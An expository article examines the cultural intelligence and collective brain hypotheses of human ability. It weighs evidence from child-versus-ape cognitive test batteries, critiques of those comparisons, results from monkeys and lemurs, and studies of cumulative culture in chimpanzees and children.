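# The cultural intelligence hypothesis and the collective brain: how much of human ability is inherited know-how

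## What the two hypotheses claim

The cultural intelligence hypothesis and the collective brain account are linked explanations, from psychology and anthropology, of why humans can do so much that other apes cannot. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, human thinking takes its distinctive form because children have early, specialised skills for learning from other people and communicating with them. In the collective brain account, the unit that produces and keeps inventions is a "collective brain", a population of people who learn from one another. On both accounts, much of what looks like individual cleverness is inherited know-how, meaning skills, techniques and knowledge that people can learn from others.

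Both hypotheses start from the same puzzle. A human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's and takes a great deal of energy to grow and run. Even with such a brain, no one alive could recreate in a lifetime the tools and knowledge they live by, as Muthukrishna and Henrich, two researchers on cultural evolution, point out in *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016). People left Africa about 60,000 years ago and had settled most of the planet's major ecosystems by about 12,000 years ago, largely without first adapting genetically. In *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, Mesoudi and Thornton (2018) quote an older version of the point from the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson, who note that the !Kung in the Kalahari, the Inuit in the Arctic and the Ache in the forests of Paraguay all have the same brain, but each people has learned different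 things in order to live there.

Social learning is learning from other people or animals, while individual learning is learning by one's own trial and reasoning. Cumulative culture is know-how that people have improved over generations until no one could have worked it out alone in a lifetime. Mesoudi and Thornton offer a looser minimum definition, in which someone changes a behaviour, others learn the change, performance improves, and the cycle repeats. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, but this habit doesn't meet even the looser definition because no meerkat improves on it afterwards. The choice of definition matters a good deal in research on animals. Morgan and Feldman (2024) conclude in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* that neither cumulative change nor accurate copying is unique to humans.

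Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2016) brought these ideas to general readers. Henrich argues in favor of them, drawing most of his cases from other people's experiments, expeditions and fieldwork. The book also combines three claims, about how children develop, why large brains evolved, and how populations invent, any of which could be true without the others.

### The claim about children

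Herrmann, Call, the psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues (2007) gave the developmental claim its standard form in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. Every child has to learn from other people how to use a language and make a living, and in many societies how to write and do mathematics. To do this, a child needs to be good at copying, communicating, and working out what other people see, want and intend, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. On this view, these early social skills allow people to acquire the many other abilities that no ape has, such as arithmetic. Herrmann and colleagues accept the implication that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human ways of thinking.

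According to the rival general intelligence hypothesis, humans are better than other apes at all kinds of thinking because their larger brains let them remember more, learn faster, reason more soundly and plan further ahead.

The two hypotheses make different predictions about young children who have not yet been much influenced by school and writing. The cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts that these children will be about level with chimpanzees in dealing with space, quantity and causes, but already well ahead in dealing with other minds. The general intelligence hypothesis predicts a similar lead in all these areas. An even lead would therefore count against the cultural hypothesis's developmental claim, as would no lead on social tasks. When Herrmann and colleagues compared chimpanzees with children aged two and a half, the children's clear lead was on the social tasks. If ten-year-olds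 beat chimpanzees at physical puzzles, that would not help decide between the hypotheses, because both predict it.

This kind of result doesn't show where the children's skills come from. Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, argues in *Grist and mills* that the skills for learning from others themselves have cultural origins. In her view, children learn how to learn from others much as they learn anything else. This fits the same test scores at two and a half without the genetic explanation that Herrmann and colleagues give for them.

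### The claim about brains

Muthukrishna and Henrich's cultural brain hypothesis is that large brains evolved, in humans and many other animals, mainly to acquire and manage useful knowledge. This is a claim about evolution, and it does not follow from the developmental claim.

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) simulated this idea in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*. Each simulated animal has a brain of size *b* and an amount of useful knowledge that cannot exceed *b*. An animal with no knowledge has a *b*²/10,000 risk of dying before it reproduces, which is 25% for a brain of size 50 and 100% for one of size 100. Knowledge lowers the risk, and lowers it faster in environments where a small amount of knowledge is more useful. An animal that learns individually gets an amount of knowledge that depends on its own brain size. An animal that learns socially gets a fraction of what its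 demonstrator (the animal it copies) knows, with random scatter around that value. This fraction is called the transmission fidelity. The main runs began with 50 groups of ten individual learners and lasted 200,000 generations.

Under most settings, the animals went on learning mainly for themselves. Muthukrishna and colleagues counted culture as cumulative when an animal with an average brain had less than one chance in a thousand of reaching its group's average level of know-how alone, and this happened only in a narrow range of settings. Copying had to be almost perfect. It also helped if the ancestors were already good individual learners, who could supply the first know-how worth copying, and if a few animals did not monopolise reproduction. Muthukrishna and colleagues treat this human take-off as a separate hypothesis, the cumulative cultural brain hypothesis, and note that it could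 be true while the general claim about animal brains is false, or the reverse.

The main evidence against the evolutionary claim would be correlations across species that differ from those it predicts. Brain size and group size correlate at 0.72 among simulated species that rely mainly on social learning, and at 0.42 among those that rely mainly on individual learning. Figures for real primates range from 0.48 to 0.61. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because other researchers had published the primate figures before the simulation existed, and rival theories also account for them. Another correlation matches less well. In real primates, brain size correlates with the length of the juvenile period at 0.61, but there is no clear relation among simulated species with a middling reliance on social learning, where Muthukrishna and colleagues place chimpanzees. They do warn that their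 simulated quantity is closer to adolescence than to the whole juvenile period. A riskier prediction is that brain size and group size should be only weakly related, or unrelated, in species whose members learn little from each other, but there is little published data on those species.

The review *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* raises a more basic objection. Living in groups has disadvantages, and a theory about sharing information explains how know-how spreads through an existing group, but not why animals form groups despite those disadvantages. The claim needs evidence that better social learners leave more descendants. The review finds only one relevant study, of female baboons, whose foraging skill around the age of weaning predicts their lifetime reproductive fitness. That suggests they have the skill before they could do most of their social learning.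 This is weak evidence for or against the claim, since it comes from one study of one kind of monkey.

Brains could also have grown for another reason and only later served culture. The reason usually proposed is Machiavellian competition, in which each gain in the ability to outwit companions forces them to catch up. Muthukrishna and colleagues allow that such competition, or the demands of coordinating a large group, may have enlarged brains before the human take-off, and that the ability to read rivals' minds then proved useful for learning from them. In that case the developmental claim would hold, but the evolutionary one would be at best half true. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, are less cautious. They write that the 56 billion neurons added over about the past two million years were "for" learning from others and teaching them, not for solving problems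 on one's own. The simulation does not support so sharp a contrast, because in it a bigger brain always improves individual learning too.

### The same name for a claim about apes

The primatologist Carel van Schaik uses "cultural intelligence hypothesis" for a related but different idea. According to Muthukrishna and colleagues, the term first appeared in a 2007 paper on great apes, Whiten and van Schaik's *The evolution of animal 'cultures' and social intelligence*, and Herrmann's team later applied it to humans. Van Schaik's developmental claim is that a young ape with many chances to learn from others picks up more skills and becomes a better problem-solver through the experience. His evolutionary claim is that species which reliably offer such chances come under selection for better learning. Because social and individual learning share many of the same mental processes, this selection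 should improve individual problem-solving too.

Orangutans allow a test because the Sumatran species is more sociable in the wild than the Bornean, and the two lines separated about a million years ago. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, tested 19 Sumatran and 14 Bornean animals in nine European zoos. To minimise differences in upbringing, they used only animals born in zoos and raised by their mothers. The apes had to reach around a transparent barrier for fruit, fish honey out of channels with a stick or a bendable rope, push food along tubes without dropping it into a trap, and unlearn a link between colour and reward. Across the seven scored tasks, the Sumatrans' odds of success were more than six times the Borneans'. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few animals, and its standard error implies a 95% range from about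 1.6 to 29 times. The Sumatrans were also more cautious with strange food and less inclined to hit or bite the apparatus.

So there is probably a difference between the species, at least in zoos, but its cause is harder to establish. With only two species to compare, the cause could be anything else that has differed between Sumatra and Borneo over a million years. One Bornean subspecies has a skull capacity about 14% below the Sumatran figure, and zoo breeding records do not separate the subspecies. This result is weaker evidence for van Schaik's version than a Bornean advantage, or no difference, would have been against it.

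The tasks were all physical. Herrmann and colleagues' hypothesis predicts that culture produces a lead on *social* tasks early in life, with little or no lead on physical ones. Van Schaik's predicts that culture should in time make a species better at physical problems as well. If human toddlers had beaten chimpanzees at everything, Herrmann's developmental claim would have failed, but van Schaik's evolutionary claim would have survived, and he could have counted the result in its favor. His version also has an internal tension. Andrew Whiten, who helped coin the term, notes in *When does cultural transmission favour or instead substitute for general intelligence?* (2017) that researchers often expect social learning to reduce the need for individual thought, since an animal that can copy a solution has less need to work it out. Whiten asks for a clearer account of when copying should select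 for intelligence and when it should replace it.

### The claim about populations

The collective brain account is about where inventions come from. Muthukrishna and Henrich contrast it with the belief that a few exceptional people come up with inventions, which then spread to everyone else. They quote the psychologist Steven Pinker, who describes an inventor who "racks his brain", as an example of this belief. They argue that inventions no more depend on a particular genius than a thought depends on a particular neuron, and they name three sources of invention.

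Serendipity is a lucky accident that someone is ready to notice. Charles Goodyear accidentally touched rubber to a hot stove and found that it toughened instead of melting. He recognized why this mattered because he already knew that a rubber company was having trouble with its product. Recombination means making something new by joining existing ideas or parts. Incremental improvement is the slow refinement of what already exists, and one person often gets the credit for the result. At least 22 people had made incandescent bulbs before Edison and Swan. Famous accidents cannot show that accidents are common among inventions in general. Muthukrishna and Henrich admit that they are arguing from examples and that they know of no systematic attempt to measure how much serendipity contributes.

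Three influences then set the pace:

- **Sociality** is the size of the population and its connectivity, which together decide how many demonstrators a learner can choose from. Most copies fall short of the original, so a difficult skill survives only if somebody now and then equals or beats the best demonstrator, and with more learners that is more likely. (Henrich had earlier put this into a formula to explain the loss of tools in Tasmania.)
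- **Transmission fidelity** rises with patient teachers, a long childhood, writing, and techniques that become simpler to carry out.
- **Transmission variance** is how widely learners' results scatter when they copy the same skill. Most deviations make things worse. But if learners can tell who is doing well and copy that person, the rare lucky deviation spreads and the failures die out.

The influences overlap. Muthukrishna and Henrich say that access to more demonstrators improves fidelity, but this access is also what they mean by sociality, so it is hard to attribute a given result to one or the other. The influences can also work against each other. When everyone can see what everyone else is doing, people settle on the same solution and variety shrinks, so the best level of connection should be below the maximum. Henrich and Muthukrishna's example is the electric car, which made up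 over a third of American car production in 1900 and largely vanished after Ford's Model T beat it on price and range in 1908. An early leader that is widely copied and quickly improved can crowd out a design that might have been better in the long run. The example is suggestive, but electric cars may have lost simply because batteries in 1908 were poor.

The collective brain hypothesis doesn't depend on why brains grew or on whether children's social skills are inborn. It assumes only that learners copy imperfectly and have some idea whom to copy, and it works just as well if Heyes is right that people acquire even this ability from their culture. The cultural intelligence hypothesis could likewise be true if the collective brain hypothesis were false. Children could be superb social learners, with brains that evolved for social learning, even if a handful of gifted people did all the inventing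 and everybody else copied them.

Evidence against the population claim would have to come from populations. The claim would be doubtful if large, well-connected societies had no richer toolkits than small, isolated ones in similar environments, or if experimental groups with more demonstrators to copy did no better at hard tasks. A long run of major inventions that owed nothing to ideas already in circulation would also count against it. Finding that bigger societies have more tools would support the claim less than it seems to, because better tools also let a society feed more people. Muthukrishna and colleagues include this effect in their simulation, where groups that know more can support more members.

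## Children and apes on the same tests: the Leipzig battery of 2007

The cultural and general intelligence hypotheses differ on what young children can already do better than apes, so testing them requires tasks that both children and apes can attempt. Herrmann and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology in Leipzig, assembled the Primate Cognition Test Battery for this purpose and gave it to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. They wanted to know whether the children would outperform the apes only on tasks about other minds, as the cultural hypothesis predicts, or by just as much on tasks about objects.

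The battery has 16 tasks in six scales, three physical and three social. The physical scales are space, quantities and causality. In the space tasks, the subject has to keep track of a reward hidden under one of several cups while the experimenter moves the cups or turns the tray. In the quantities tasks, the subject chooses the larger of two amounts. In the causality tasks, the subject uses clues such as the rattle of a cup with something in it or, in one task, rakes in a reward with a stick. The social scales are social learning (opening a tube after watching someone else do it), communication (such as finding a reward that someone points to) and theory of mind (following another person's gaze, or working out what someone is trying and failing to do).

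The chimpanzees were 3 to 21 years old and lived in two African sanctuaries. The orangutans, aged 3 to 10, lived in a care centre in Indonesia. The children had been talking for about a year. Each subject spent a total of three to five hours with the same human experimenter over several days. The children sat behind a Plexiglas window with holes to point through, and the apes sat behind a similar window or a mesh panel.

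On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged 68% correct, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children averaged 74%, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%. The cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts this pattern.

### Beneath the averages

The scores on single tasks are much less even. These are ten of the 16:

| Task | Trials | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
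|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: choose the cup that rattles | 6 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Shape: choose the cover with a bump | 6 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Tool properties: choose the tool that will work | 15 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Tool use: rake in a reward with a stick | 1 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Object permanence: track a reward moved out of sight | 9 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Transposition: track a cup as cups change places | 9 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
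| Social learning: open a tube after a demonstration | 3 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Pointing cups: show someone where the reward is | 4 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Gaze following | 9 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Intentions: find the cup someone is trying to open | 6 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The social score is an unweighted average of the three social scales, so the three trials of social learning make up a third of it. Without them, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 0.38 to 0.20, which is still a clear lead. The children were ahead on every social task except pointing, where the three species were level.

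The tie on the physical tasks is more fragile because it depends heavily on a single trial, in which the subject had to rake in a reward with a stick. The chimpanzees usually passed and the children usually failed, and the trial counts for a quarter of the causality scale. Without it, the children average 0.80 on causality and the chimpanzees 0.63, and the overall physical averages become 0.73 and 0.67. Still, there is no particular reason to leave the task out, since getting food with a stick is a good test of physical skill.

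Guessing also narrows the gap between the children's and chimpanzees' scores on the physical tasks. Herrmann and colleagues note that a subject could succeed by chance on 90% of the physical tasks, but on only 33% of the social ones. A subject who guesses between two cups will be right half the time. On the noise task, the children scored 0.85 and the chimpanzees 0.61, which is what one would expect if the children picked up the clue on about 70% of trials and the chimpanzees on about 22%, and both guessed on the rest.

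The children were also better than either ape species at inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a tempting but wrong response. In all three species, subjects with more of it did better on the physical tasks but not on the social ones. So the children already had one fairly general advantage, although it didn't give them a higher average on the physical tasks.

Herrmann and colleagues also consider the possibility that humans are special in grasping hidden causes in general, with other minds as one example. The children did better on the three causality tasks that require a judgment before acting, while the chimpanzees did better on the one that consists of handling a tool. The cause of a rattling noise is hidden, and so is the cause of a person's behaviour, if intentions count as causes. Herrmann and colleagues reply that a grasp of hidden causes could have evolved first for understanding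 people and only later have spread to objects, but we can't tell which came first from the scores of living children and apes. The hidden-causes reading also doesn't easily explain the largest gap in the table, because a child can copy the way someone opens a tube without inferring anything hidden.

The social learning task measures something fairly narrow. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, repeated it with monkeys and counted a success only when the animal used the demonstrator's method. An animal that noticed there was food but got it another way would fail. Psychologists call getting the food another way emulation, and copying the method imitation. Tomasello (2018) recalls that his group once concluded that chimpanzees emulate and children imitate, and says later research has forced them to soften this conclusion.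 The score of 0.10 is therefore better evidence that chimpanzees seldom copy a person's method than that they learn little by watching.

### Cages, age and experience

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, reject this way of comparing species. They examine nine studies that reported better social understanding in children than in apes, including the 2007 battery, and in eight of them they find the same five differences between the groups besides species. Only the apes were in cages. The apes had mostly grown up in institutions, without the pointing, showing and handing over of things that children in Europe experience every day. Researchers recruited most of the children through advertisements, but used whatever captive apes they had access to. The test procedures differed. The two groups also differed in age, and in the 2007 battery their ages did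 not overlap.

Leavens and colleagues compare this with early American intelligence testing, in which long-settled residents outscored recent immigrants. The psychologist Carl Brigham attributed the gap to ancestry, though the obvious explanation was that the residents knew the language and customs better. He later withdrew the claim.

One of their examples shows how much a detail of procedure can matter. An experiment tested whether infants and apes would point at something from a distance, but the toys were less than two metres from the infants, while the food was six metres from the apes. About half the infants pointed without moving closer, and none of the ten apes did. When Leavens and colleagues put food roughly as far from 166 chimpanzees as the toys had been from the infants, about half the chimpanzees signalled without moving closer.

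Some of the five differences weaken the 2007 result less than others. A cage or an unrepresentative sample should also lower an ape's scores on physical tasks, yet the chimpanzees scored about as well as the children on those. Even if the scores understated the chimpanzees' physical ability, the contrast between the physical and social tasks would still need explaining. The objection about cages is also weaker here than in other studies, because a window separated the children from the experimenter too.

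Herrmann and colleagues anticipated some of the other objections. They say that earlier studies with the same social tasks gave no sign that apes do worse with a human partner than with another ape. The apes didn't seem uneasy either, since they were bolder than the children with new people and objects, and their boldness didn't predict their social scores. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind*, from 2025, also defends using human demonstrators, on the grounds that many primates follow the gaze of both humans and their own species. This argument supports using humans in tests of gaze following more than in tests of copying.

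The age difference is easier to remove. *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber, Herrmann, Tomasello and two others, 2014) compared 48 German children with 49 chimpanzees and bonobos of about the same age, two to four years. It used a different battery, with nine social tasks and five physical ones. At age two, the children and apes did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children were already ahead on the social ones. So the 2007 pattern doesn't depend on comparing toddlers with adult apes. However, largely the same researchers ran both studies, and in some tasks the apes were still behind mesh when the children were not.

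Most of Wobber's apes were orphans, which might have lowered their scores. When she compared 13 orphans with 13 apes raised by their mothers, she found no significant difference on the social tasks, but the mother-raised apes did better on the physical ones. So if being orphaned lowered the apes' scores, it seems to have done so on the physical tasks, where they tied with the children.

The remaining objection, about experience with people, is the most serious of the five because such experience would help with the social tasks in particular. Leavens and colleagues point out that human infants are about nine months old before they follow a pointing finger to something nearby, and almost twice that age before they follow one to something behind them. An ape that fails the test after less practice than this may only need more. The tie on pointing in the 2007 battery fits this explanation quite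 well. Those apes depended on people for food, so they had good reason to learn to show a person what they wanted, and less reason to learn to read a person's hints.

### Apes raised among people

Comparing orphaned apes with mother-raised ones cannot settle the matter, since neither group grew up in anything like a human family. People have raised a few apes much as they would raise a child, often with some language training, and researchers call these apes "enculturated". Leavens and colleagues point to an experiment from Tomasello's group on using a pointing gesture to find a hidden object, in which children aged two and a half to three beat the apes on average. That average hid the results of two of the eight apes, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika, who had grown up among people and did about as well as the children.

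Russell, Lyn and Schaeffer (2011) made a broader comparison in *The Role of Socio-Communicative Rearing Environments*, giving social and physical tasks to enculturated apes and to apes from ordinary zoo and laboratory conditions. The enculturated apes did better overall, especially on communication, and their results were very similar to published results for children of two and a half. Early care seems to matter even among chimpanzees in institutions. *Emotional engagements predict and enhance social cognition in young chimpanzees* reports significant differences in joint attention and cooperation between two groups that human carers had raised differently in nurseries.

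These findings are a problem for the claim that children's social lead comes from skills specific to their species. They are less of a problem for the broader idea that culture builds minds, and Russell and colleagues say their result supports some assumptions of the cultural intelligence hypothesis. If an ape needs many years of intensive human company to reach the level of a toddler, then children probably do bring some special readiness to learn from others. If the two and a half years a child has had would be enough for an ape too, there is much less left for such a readiness to explain. Researchers would have to match apes and children on experience as well as age to find out.

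A normal ape's score is also hard to establish. Kalan and Tennie (2026), in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, a joint review by a researcher on wild apes and one on captive apes, describe influences that could lower or raise it. Many captive apes lost their mothers young, which may have harmed their development. But contact with people tends to make captive apes more curious, and orangutans in zoos spend more time closely watching one another than wild ones do. Kalan and Tennie conclude that nobody should treat the scores of traumatised or deprived apes as the upper limit for their species. This caution applies to the 2007 social scores, which came largely from apes in sanctuaries.

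Even if the children's lead survived all these checks, it could have come from their first years of life. Kliesch (2025), in *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans*, proposes that the lead starts with babies' inability to move around. As Moore (2025) summarises the idea in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, a curious young chimpanzee can go and look at things, but a human baby is alert long before it can crawl, so it has to learn by watching its carers, and the habit persists. On this account, slow motor development would explain part of the lead that Herrmann and colleagues attribute to specialised social skills. Heyes instead holds that children learn from their culture how to learn from others, but either process would produce the same scores at two and a half.

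Chimpanzees do take an interest in social life. *Chimpanzees and children are curious about social interactions*, a 2025 comparison, tested whether both species would do more to see two individuals interacting than one acting alone, and both did show this kind of curiosity. The study included 27 chimpanzees at Ngamba Island in Uganda, one of the sanctuaries that took part in 2007. It measured interest, not skill, so it neither repeats nor contradicts the battery.

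### Monkeys and lemurs take the battery

If the battery measures intelligence well, animals with much smaller brains should score lower than apes. Schmitt and colleagues gave the battery to 13 long-tailed macaques and five olive baboons. The chimpanzees beat the macaques on the space scale and both monkey species on the causality scale, but the causality difference arose mainly because no monkey used the stick successfully. Monkeys and apes did not differ significantly on quantities, social learning or communication. The macaques did better than both ape species on the theory-of-mind scale.

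Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020), in *The lemur baseline*, extended the comparison to smaller brains by testing three species of lemur. The smallest, the grey mouse lemur, has a brain of 1.6 cubic centimetres, compared with about 368 for a chimpanzee. The lemurs scored lower than the apes on the physical tasks, mainly those about space. The seven species of apes, monkeys and lemurs did not differ significantly on the social tasks as a whole.

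Some of the individual scores are hard to take at face value. The ring-tailed lemurs got 0.84 on the intentions task, almost exactly the children's score, and the baboons got 0.82. The macaques followed the experimenter's gaze on 0.57 of trials, more often than the children did. Lemurs are unlikely to understand intentions as well as toddlers do and much better than chimpanzees do. Both teams suggest a simpler explanation for the intentions scores, that the animal goes to the cup the person's hand has been near. The baboons had also done choice experiments before. Leavens and colleagues argue more generally that the same behaviour can come from understanding other minds or from ordinary learning, and that it's impossible to tell which from the behaviour alone.

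The tests can also miss abilities that a species has. No lemur species looked up more often when a human did than it did anyway, although ring-tailed lemurs follow the gaze of other lemurs. No lemur or macaque copied the demonstrator in the social learning task. When almost every species scores near zero, the task may be too hard, or depend too much on human hands, to reveal differences between them. Fichtel and colleagues add that with two or three cups to choose from, an animal loses little by guessing. They cite an experiment in which marmosets and squirrel monkeys did better at a memory task when the number of options rose from two to nine.

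These results can be read as support for the cultural intelligence hypothesis. Social scores stay roughly flat from lemurs to chimpanzees and then jump in children, as one would expect if social intelligence had evolved unusually fast in the human line. Schmitt and colleagues take this view, with the reservation that the social tasks were designed around human skills. I see no similar way to defend the tie between children and chimpanzees on the physical tasks as evidence for the hypothesis, because tasks that often fail to separate a chimpanzee from a macaque could easily fail to separate a chimpanzee from a somewhat more able child.

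### From toddlers to adults

Children improve quickly at physical tasks, so at some age their scores are bound to pass those of chimpanzees. The cultural hypothesis, as Herrmann and colleagues state it, requires a tie on these tasks only at *some* early age. A tie at two and a half is therefore not very surprising in itself. The children's large lead on the social tasks at that age is more informative.

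The tie on physical tasks ends early. In Wobber's study, the children were detectably ahead of the apes on these tasks at three and far ahead at four, before any of them had started school. Their lead on social tasks also grew. Four-year-old children scored more than 30 percentage points higher than two-year-olds on both kinds of task, while four-year-old apes did no better than two-year-old apes.

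Apes might develop later, perhaps after weaning at about four, when they have to find all their own food. To check this, Wobber tested 44 young chimpanzees and bonobos once a year for three years, covering ages two to eight. Over that time they gained about nine points on the physical tasks and six on the social ones. Six adults who took the same tests showed no significant improvement, so the young apes' gains probably didn't come from practice. Most of the apes couldn't work out an experimenter's goal until they were seven, whereas most children could at two. At eight, most of the apes still couldn't copy an action or complete something the experimenter had tried and failed to do.

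So children pull ahead of apes on social tasks first and on physical tasks later, as one would expect if social skills help children acquire the rest. Wobber also found that certain social tasks seemed to be prerequisites for physical ones in children, because no child passed the physical task without passing the social one. In apes, the physical tasks more often came first. This is suggestive, but an easy task will look like a prerequisite for a hard one even if it doesn't help anyone learn it. For example, two-year-olds find it easy to look up at the face of someone who has just teased them, and this task came out as a prerequisite for seven others.

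A supporter of the general intelligence hypothesis can explain the same order differently. A large brain takes a long time to mature, so its general advantages might hardly show at age two and become obvious by four. The results count against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which humans have an equal lead in everything from the start, but are compatible with a general advantage that appears later.

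This is also why equal scores at two and a half can't show that adult humans and adult chimpanzees have equal capacities for physical reasoning. The chimpanzees in the 2007 study were ten years old on average, and most had little development left, while the children had barely begun theirs. Judging by Wobber's results, the children were also improving several times faster. The two hypotheses disagree about how much of that faster improvement comes from a growing brain and how much from what other people teach and show the child.

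Schmitt and colleagues wanted adult humans to take the battery too. Testing adults would represent the species more fairly, but it wouldn't separate the hypotheses, because adults have both mature brains and decades of inherited know-how.

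## Which animals build on what others have learned

The children in the Leipzig battery were far better than apes at copying how someone opened a tube. Copying preserves a technique, but know-how accumulates only if learners also improve on it. *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (Dean, Kendal and colleagues, 2012) looked for accumulation directly by giving the same puzzle box to groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys.

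### A puzzle box with three stages

At the first stage, the subject slid a door sideways and got a small reward. At the second, pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward. At the third, turning a dial released the door again, giving access to the best reward. The apes and monkeys got carrot, apple and grape, in that order, and the children got increasingly attractive stickers. The box had doors, buttons and dials on its left and right sides, so two individuals could work at it together.

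The children were three and four years old and came from nursery schools in Fife, Scotland. They had far less time than the animals:

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Capuchins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 35 in eight groups | 33 in four groups | one group of 22, later 17 |
| Time with the box, per group | 2.5 hours | 30 hours | 53 hours |
| Got as far as stage 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Reached stage 3 | 15 | 1 | 0 |

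Five of the eight groups of children had at least two members who reached stage 3. No solution beyond stage 1 spread from one chimpanzee to another.

To check whether the chimpanzees had simply lacked a good example, Dean and colleagues trained one female from each of four other groups to reach stage 3 reliably, then returned her to her group. These females solved the whole box about 150 times in each of eight three-hour sessions. Their companions learned stage 1 but not stages 2 and 3.

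The study also compared eight explanations for why other animals lack cumulative culture. Four concerned group life or temperament: thieves take the rewards, dominant animals hog the box, nobody watches low-ranking inventors, or animals stop exploring once they have a solution that works. The results supported only the other four, which concerned the social skills of teaching, communication, imitation and generosity. The children instructed one another 23 times, always in words ("push that button there"), and gave away stickers 215 times. No chimpanzee or capuchin did anything comparable. Of the 15 children who reached stage 3, nine had received instruction, 11 had received a gift and 11 had mostly copied what they had just seen. All 15 had at least one of these three advantages. Of the 16 who got no further than stage 1, none had received instruction and ten had none of the three advantages.

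Dean and colleagues conclude that these behaviours caused the children's success. They argue that cleverness might explain why a child both copies more and solves more, but not why *other* children teach that child or give it stickers. This overlooks differences between groups. Children cannot teach each other how the dial works until someone in their group has worked it out, and in three of the eight groups the children showed little interest in the box or soon lost interest. So the correlation between instruction and success (0.60) may partly reflect which group a child was in. Success was even more strongly correlated with having one's stickers stolen (0.80), presumably because successful children had more to steal. The evidence that the species differ is much stronger than the evidence about which behaviour caused the difference.

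Chimpanzee researcher Victoria Horner commented on the experiment in Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*. She noted that chimpanzees can imitate and behave generously, and thought cumulative culture might be extremely rare in them rather than totally absent.

Other studies have also given more support to one explanation that Dean and colleagues rejected, that chimpanzees stick with methods they already know. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, chimpanzees practised a laborious way of getting a token out of a box and then watched a high-ranking female use a quicker one. Only a small minority switched, but most of those who watched a skilled companion did so once the experimenters had made the old method much less efficient. Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural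 learning in children*, studied 167 American children aged three to five, and most of those who had first learned an inefficient method switched to a better one after seeing it. The two findings on chimpanzees may be compatible, because with the three-stage box an animal earned rewards by adding a step to what it already did, while in the later experiment it had to give up a habit.

### What one ape could invent alone

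Claudio Tennie, who studies apes in captivity, has proposed a more general reason why their traditions don't accumulate. A species' "zone of latent solutions" is the set of techniques that its members could each invent alone in suitable conditions. Tennie hypothesizes that ape traditions include only techniques from this zone. A young chimpanzee may learn from others where the nuts are, or that stones are worth handling, which makes it more likely to discover nut-cracking, but it would still work out the technique for itself. If he is right, each generation can get only as far as a single ape could get alone.

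The main evidence comes from captive apes that invent techniques they have never seen. *Spontaneous reoccurrence of "scooping", a wild tool-use behaviour, in naïve chimpanzees* reports this for a technique that wild chimpanzees use to collect algae with tools. Other researchers have reported the same for nut-cracking in chimpanzees and for the way gorillas eat nettles.

This evidence shows that apes *can* do without copying, but not that wild apes do. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, point out that people learn many things from others that they could easily have invented. They also describe an experiment in the wild that gave a different result. A community of chimpanzees that did not crack nuts had access to nuts, stones and already opened nuts for more than a year. About 20 animals made roughly 100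 visits, and none cracked a nut. Critics replied that the animals may not have wanted the nuts.

Humans have a zone of latent solutions too. In *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes' tool-use behaviours*, Reindl, Beck and colleagues (2016) gave children aged two to three and a half 12 problems modelled on great apes' tool use, without showing them what to do. Children spontaneously used tools in 11 of the 12, though this does not mean that most children solved each task. They used tools more often in tasks that correspond to common behaviours among wild apes. This suggests that toddlers and apes start with similar abilities to invent tool use, which fits their nearly equal scores on the physical tasks in the Leipzig battery. However, *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* points out that no two-year-old is free of cultural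 influence, because children live among people who use tools from the day they are born.

### Skills that animals learned but failed to invent

Tennie's hypothesis predicts that apes will not learn a technique from others if they could not invent it themselves. Van Leeuwen and colleagues tested this with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at the Chimfunshi sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a box, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open against a spring, drop the ball into a hole in the drawer, and push the drawer back. For three months each group had a working box and about 75 balls. The chimpanzees tried often but never succeeded. The boxes then stayed for another eight months with only occasional checks, and keepers never found a ball inside.

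The researchers next trained one female in each group, in eight sessions of about 20 minutes, and ran 39 two-hour sessions with the whole group. Fourteen other chimpanzees learned the skill. Each had watched at least nine successful attempts from within a metre and a half, and some had watched more than 200. Those who had seen more solutions tended to learn sooner. At the low end of the estimate, a typical female who had watched ten learned 5.6 times as fast as one who had watched none. Taken alone, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that social learning accounted for as little as 18.5% of the successes. So low a figure is hard to believe, because all 66 chimpanzees had failed over the preceding months.

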